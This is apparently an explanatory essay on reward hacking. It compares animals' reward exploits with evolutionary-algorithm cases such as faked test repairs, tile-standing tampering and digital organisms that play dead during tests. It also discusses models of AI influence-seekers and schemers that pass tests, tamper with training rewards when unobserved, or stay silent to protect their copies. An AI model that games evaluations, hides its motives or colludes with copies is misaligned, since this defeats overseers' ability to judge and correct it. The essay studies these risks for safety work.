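An animal could in principle reward itself by imagining food or believing that it was safe. Tomasik notes that this is hard, since an animal running from a predator can't easily convince itself that it is relaxing on a beach. Ancestors that could do so would have left few descendants, so natural selection may have removed the ability long ago. It's also possible that brains never had it. Nobody can test which explanation is right by comparing today's animals with the ones that died out.

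Male primates also masturbate, which gives them a sexual reward without a mate. Evolution has not removed this old exploit, most likely because it only slightly reduces how many offspring they have.

### Two readings of the same animals

Some people see animals as evidence that a simple process can control a much more capable one. Genes are far simpler and slower than the brains they help to build, yet those brains mostly guide animals to feed, mate and care for their young. The argument draws on biomimicry, the practice of looking to nature for solutions to engineering problems, and compares people to genes and a superintelligent AI to the brain. If natural selection has achieved this control in millions of species, AI designers may be able to learn from how it did so.

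One proposed lesson is to avoid relying on a single reward. Natural selection has given animals many narrow rewards, such as those for food, warmth, mates and safety. A reward for overall fitness would arrive too late to learn from, and would be easier for the animal to hack or for other animals to manipulate. An animal that finds a way to fake one narrow reward still has the others.

The electrode experiments show that having separate rewards gives an animal only limited protection against exploits. An animal can't eat and flee at once, so its brain has to compare the rewards somewhere, and Shizgal's rats compared sugar and electrical stimulation as if on one scale. An exploit that acts where rewards are compared can outweigh every narrow reward, as the stimulation did for the rats that neglected both food and water.

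Ainslie takes the opposite view of animals in a commentary on an article about *proxy failure*, the tendency of a measure to diverge from the goal it stands for when something optimises the measure. Here the proxy is reward and the goal is fitness. Ainslie argues that "adaptiveness inevitably diverges from rewardingness". Natural selection shaped the reward mechanism, but the rewards it specifies go out of date when circumstances change, and correcting them takes generations. Within a lifetime, people can only pursue what they find rewarding. Ainslie calls the connection between human welfare and fitness purely historic and notes that birth control raises welfare while lowering the number of offspring.

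If every goal rests on reward, it is hard to say what makes an addiction a mistake. Ainslie answers that an addictive reward produces a preference that doesn't last. One possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply at first and more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days, and that taking a drink worth 4 means losing a reward of 10 three days later. Ten days beforehand, the drink is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and the later reward 10/14, or 0.71, so the person plans to stay sober. When the drink is available immediately, it is worth 4 and the later reward only 2.5. This reversal can't happen with a constant daily discount factor γ, because the later reward is always multiplied by an extra γ³ relative to the drink, however far away both are.

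The other cause is a burst of appetite that people fail to anticipate. It would fit the thirsty rats that preferred current to water only after a free sample. The woman with the thalamic electrode also fits Ainslie's description, since her preference kept reversing. She asked for limits on her use of the stimulator, then soon wanted it back. Contraception usually doesn't fit, because someone who is still glad at 70 to have had no children had a stable goal that failed only by the standard of evolutionary fitness.

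Each reading explains different observations. The biomimetic argument explains how animals behave in environments like their ancestors'. A rat short of salt finds salt more rewarding, and a rat that has to earn all its food works harder when each portion requires more work. The argument also explains defences against old tricks. Males in some species court females with fake gifts of food, and females have evolved to be suspicious of them. Ainslie's account explains why electrodes, purified drugs and the pill work so well, since all are only a few generations old. But if his account were the whole explanation, we would expect most wild animals to have more trouble with their rewards than they do.

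Both sides agree that natural selection corrects reward functions slowly, and only after they have done damage. They disagree about which cases to treat as typical. For an AI designer, the answer depends on how quickly the agent's surroundings will change. An AI that can invent new shortcuts to reward is more like people, who can make drugs and implant electrodes, than like a wild rat.

The evidence for the biomimetic argument is also subject to survivorship bias. The animals alive today descend from the successes, while countless others learned to pursue the wrong things and died, and most species are extinct. People who build a powerful AI can't count on so many attempts. One reply is that natural selection solves every problem by trial and error, even those an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures doesn't show how difficult it would be to design a good reward function on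 purpose.

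## Artificial evolution, where fitness is itself a score

An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of programs, copies some of them with random changes, discards the rest and repeats. Evolving agents this way doesn't by itself give them the protection against wireheading that animals have. That protection depends on what signal determines which agents the algorithm copies, and on whether the agents can influence that signal.

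### Copying and scoring

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of selection. In one, programs copy themselves and compete for computing time or memory. Avida, a platform for experiments on evolution, works this way. Each program carries out its own instructions in order, including the ones that copy it, so its success depends on how fast it replicates (*Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators*, 2015). Faster programs become more common without anyone having to measure their speed.

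The other kind, which engineers use most, is like horse breeding. A researcher writes a *fitness function*, a program that scores each candidate, and the algorithm copies the candidates with the highest scores.

Suppose the cleaning robots no longer build their own copies. Instead, their owner reads the score in each robot's memory and has a factory copy the robot with the highest score. A robot that writes 100 into its score now leaves more offspring than any robot that cleans, and if its copies inherit the trick, they fill the next generation.

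GenProg is an algorithm that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues report a case of reward gaming in which GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, since an empty list has nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched target files on the computer. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. The deletion tampered with the inputs of the fitness function, even though no candidate had any concept of a score.

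Selection works on differences between scores, so an exploit that gives every candidate the top score offers no advantage to the one that found it. The fitness function becomes constant and the population drifts at random, which spoils the search. An exploit that raises only the score of the candidate that found it also spoils the search, but it spreads because selection favors that candidate.

A fitness formula can follow biology closely and still have this weakness. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each simulated agent a list of genes and reward it for its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, weighted by the fraction of genes they share. If two agents share three of their four genes, each also gets three quarters of the other's payoff. This makes relatives cooperate, as in nature. But an agent able to edit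 its list could copy the list of a neighbour with high payoffs and collect more reward without any agent leaving more offspring.

### Four algorithms and two exploits

Researchers at the University of Oslo tested evolutionary algorithms on two grid tasks that allow reward tampering. The first was the rocks-and-diamonds world again, but its reward function starts out correct, so flipping either parameter makes it wrong. In the second task, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on how many plants look watered. Standing on one tile makes them all look watered, much as the cleaning robot's cloth made the floor look clean.

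An episode lasted 100 steps. The researchers also kept a safety score, which counted only reward earned in the intended way, and hid it from the algorithms. Each of the four algorithms evolved small neural networks to control the agent:

- NEAT selects for reward alone. It protects variety in the structure of the networks, but not in how they behave.
- Novelty search ignores reward and favours networks that behave differently from the others.
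- Novelty search with local competition (NSLC) favours novelty too, but also compares the rewards of networks that behave alike.
- MAP-Elites sorts behaviour into cells and keeps the network with the highest reward in each cell.

The last three need a description of behaviour to compare. The researchers tried descriptions made for each task, such as where the diamond and the rocks ended up, or how many plants the agent had watered and how many places it had visited. They also tried generic descriptions that require no knowledge of the task. For the two kinds of novelty search, the generic description was the full list of 100 moves. For MAP-Elites, it was how often the agent chose each of the four directions.

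Every combination had ten runs of a million evaluations each:

| Algorithm | Description of behaviour | Rocks and diamonds | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | None | No well-behaved agent in any run | No well-behaved agent in any run |
| Novelty search | Task-specific | Intended solution in all ten runs | Some watering, below human level |
| NSLC and MAP-Elites | Task-specific | Intended solution in all ten runs | Some agents close to human level |
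| Novelty search | Generic | No well-behaved agents | No well-behaved agents |
| NSLC | Generic | Intended solution in many runs | The whole population tampered |
| MAP-Elites | Generic | Intended solution in many runs | No agent with a high safety score |

Novelty search found the intended solution to the first task without using the reward. It selects agents only for how unusual their behaviour is, so an agent gains no advantage from raising its reward by tampering. Most of the agents it kept were still useless, because an agent can behave unusually without being good at anything.

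The generic descriptions failed in the tomato task because agents can differ in ways that don't matter. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible lists of moves, or about 10⁶⁰, so a population can count as varied even if every agent goes to the tampering tile, as long as they take different routes. Including the number of plants watered in the description separates tampering agents from watering agents, but someone has to know that watering matters.

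The tomato task was also harder because tampering was so easy. An agent only had to find one tile and stay there, whereas proper watering required it to find dry plants repeatedly. An agent that has just begun to water plants earns less than one that stands on the tile, so an algorithm that favours reward discards it before its descendants can develop the skills that good watering requires. In the rocks-and-diamonds task, pushing the diamond into the goal area was simpler than the best way of tampering, so the algorithms could find agents that did the task before tampering agents outscored them. Metoyer's agents also failed to learn their task when they could reset their needs with a single action.

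Even when a population contains honest agents, its owner still has to find them, because ranking the agents by reward puts the tampering ones on top. To find one, the Oslo researchers went down the ranking, discarded every agent that cheated, and stopped at the first that earned all its reward honestly in three evaluations. This method found a reasonably good agent in every population that NSLC and MAP-Elites had evolved with the task-specific descriptions.

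The check relied on the hidden safety score, however. An owner with real robots would have to recognise cheating in some other way. Variety reduces the owner's task, because checking the top of one ranking takes much less work than judging a million evaluations, but it doesn't help if the cheating looks like good work.

### The organisms that played dead

Selection on actual copying can also go wrong when organisms must pass a test before they can copy themselves. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. The organisms could also evolve to perform tasks that sped up their copying, which would have confused the results, so Ofria tried to stop their copying rate from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it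 if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop replicating. They appeared dead in the test, and afterwards they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Ofria had meant to remove organisms that replicated fast, but the test removed only those that replicated fast during the test. The main environment still favoured fast replication. A mutant's success therefore depended on both its chance of passing the test and its replication rate afterwards. Playing dead during the test improved a mutant's chance of passing without slowing its later replication.

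Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment, so organisms could no longer distinguish the two. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of going undetected.

This gamble can favour the mutants, because a mutant faces the test only once but copies faster in every later generation. Suppose half the mutants fail, and the survivors' line grows by 25 per cent per generation relative to its neighbours. After four generations it has grown by a factor of 1.25⁴, or 2.44, relative to them, which more than makes up for losing half at the start.

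The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, during the experiment, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because this check measured replication directly, an organism could pass it only by not replicating faster, which was what Ofria wanted.

None of these organisms faked a copy or gained from a false reward. Selection on real copying protected them from that error, as it does animals, but it did not protect the experimenter, because organisms could leave more real copies by faking the test.

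### What counts as reproduction for an AI system

People and programs decide which AI systems continue. A developer may keep the model from one training run out of many, deploy it as thousands of copies, use its output as training data, or make it the starting point for the next version. Each of these choices leaves something like offspring, although AI systems don't breed.

The decision to copy a system usually depends on test results, users' ratings or sales, though, and the system's behaviour can influence all of these. If a test score determines which run is kept, a system that cheats on the test will leave more copies than an honest one with a lower score. In this respect, it is more like Ofria's organisms than a warbler, which can't increase its number of chicks by misleading an observer.

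*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analyses language-model agents that change themselves without asking a person to approve each step. For an agent to count as self-evolving, a fitness signal must guide its changes, the changes must last beyond the current session, and the agent must decide for itself when to change and what to modify. The signal may be a number, a written critique or the outcome.

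Such an agent can change its model's parameters, its stored memories and instructions, its tools, or the structure that connects its parts. Groups of agents can also evolve by sharing what they know. A model that both writes and scores its own training examples can favour whatever it scores highly, much like Africa and Ting's self-grading models. An agent that rewrites its structure may also change the rules by which it makes and selects changes. Lin and colleagues point out that the process can then alter any safeguard built into that structure.

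What successors inherit matters as much as how the system chooses them. A self-evolving agent can pass on what it has learned, whereas a rat with an electrode in its brain can't pass the electrode to its offspring. If the agent discovers how to raise its fitness signal falsely and stores the method as a memory or a tool, its successors start with the exploit, and the inflated signal makes the system more likely to keep it.

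### When all the copies face the same judgement

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of selection among copies of an agent. Many copies, together called a lineage, face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two options, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose it produce m copies each, and the others produce none.

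Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the rest. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if the whole lineage always chooses the task, it dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average.

If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm,

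log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), so the best share is f = 0.8. The lineage grows fastest when it divides its copies in the same proportion as the environment divides its rewards. With m = 2, the figures are:

| Share choosing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
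| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction |

Always choosing the task is therefore best for a copy that seeks its own reward, but fatal for the lineage. This result depends on all copies receiving the same judgement. If each copy were judged independently, always choosing the task would be best for the lineage too. If all copies share a judgement in half of the generations, the lineage does best when 88 per cent of copies choose the task.

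Brennan and colleagues then consider a sandbox, a test environment with an automatic scorer that checks only whether the agent completed the task. The best share there is 100 per cent, whatever goals the designer gave the agent. Selection in the sandbox favours the lineage that will die out in an environment that also rewards conduct. For a developer, the danger comes before the lineage dies out, because it breaks the rule every time until someone stops copying it.

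They also trained small neural networks in a simulated environment of this kind. A network that learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on its whole history, divided its choices in nearly the right proportions. Networks trained to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often. So training on reward and selection on long-run growth can favour different behaviour even when both use the same information.

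Memory also affected how often the networks broke rules in situations where people never reward rule-breaking. After a period in the sandbox with about 21 examples of each situation, the prediction network that practised on its whole history broke rules about 12 per cent of the time. One that learned only from the newest example broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four examples. These networks are very small, and Brennan and colleagues leave open whether language models behave the same way.

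For reward tampering, the model's most important assumption is that the copies can't influence which action the environment rewards or what the evaluator sees. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't cover agents that manipulate their evaluators. Suppose one lineage finds a way to make the evaluator record a success whatever its copies do. All of them then reproduce, so the lineage grows by a factor of m each generation, while the best honest lineage averages about 0.61m. Starting from one copy in a million, the manipulators would make up half the population after about 28 generations.

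### Seeking reward and seeking to be selected

Ofria's organisms show that selection can favour an agent that cheats even if the agent doesn't want anything. But an AI system may understand how its developers choose between systems, and could therefore try to be chosen.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* traces how a system's motives affect their own survival. In its main example, a coding agent's actions affect which tests its code passes and how a reward model scores the work. These two results make up the agent's reward. The reward determines how much training strengthens whatever produced the actions, and therefore how much influence it has once the system is in use. A motive is fit, in this sense, if acting on it preserves its influence.

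Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where its developers record rewards. If it edits the log, it gets what it wants, but the number that the training algorithm uses stays the same, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. The agent is like an animal with an electrode, whose reward brings it no extra offspring. If the agent instead edits the number that the algorithm uses, training strengthens whatever led to the edit. If it can edit neither number, it has to pass the tests, which raises both. Whether training favours the same motive therefore depends on what the agent can edit.

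A *reward-seeker* wants a high reward in the current episode. An *influence-seeker* wants to keep shaping what the system does, and seeks reward only as far as that helps. As long as reward alone decides what survives, the two behave alike and no test score can distinguish them, because earning reward is the best way to be selected.

A reward-seeker and an influence-seeker can behave differently even during training. Redwood Research notes that many algorithms limit how much a single update can change the policy, so beyond a certain point a larger reward doesn't strengthen an action any further. In a simplified case, the algorithm treats every reward above 1 as 1, and an agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of 100. A reward-seeker takes the gamble, which is worth 10 on average, while an influence-seeker takes the guaranteed 1, because the gamble would strengthen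 it only one time in ten. Training with such a limit would slightly favour the influence-seeker.

The difference becomes much larger once developers examine a system before they deploy it. In Redwood Research's honest tests, a reward-seeker that trusts the developers takes the maximum reward, while an influence-seeker declines it in order to stay in use. An agent that does what its developers intended also declines, so the test can't distinguish it from the influence-seeker.

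Such a test can still be worth running. Suppose 90 per cent of training runs produce a reward-seeker, 9 per cent an agent with the intended motives and 1 per cent an influence-seeker. If the developers discard every reward-seeker and retrain from scratch until a system passes, the system they deploy will have the intended motives 90 per cent of the time, but the chance that it is an influence-seeker also rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If they instead train the failed systems to pass the test, some may only learn to hide their motives.

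An influence-seeker would not be a wirehead in the usual sense, because it has no use for a high reward that doesn't affect its selection. It would leave its reward program alone if tampering were likely to get it withdrawn, but it would tamper with the reward used in training if this strengthened it and nobody was likely to notice. A reward-seeker that monitors another copy of itself will probably report misconduct if reporting earns reward. An influence-seeker might keep quiet to protect its copies, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw all of them, including the monitor.

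Agents with other aims can look the same from outside. A *schemer* also tries to pass every test, because it wants something it can achieve only by staying in use, such as long-term power. *The behavioral selection model* also describes a "wireheader", which wants an internal state that training has linked to success, much as evolution linked happiness to useful things in people. It would mostly behave as though it wanted to be selected, but unlike an influence-seeker, it would choose a machine that gave it that internal state and nothing else.

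These are idealised types, and Redwood Research expects real systems to mix them. None of the arguments shows that training has produced an influence-seeker. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. A system that behaves well in every test may have good motives, may want to be deployed, or may just have survived many rounds of selection by behaving well when tested.
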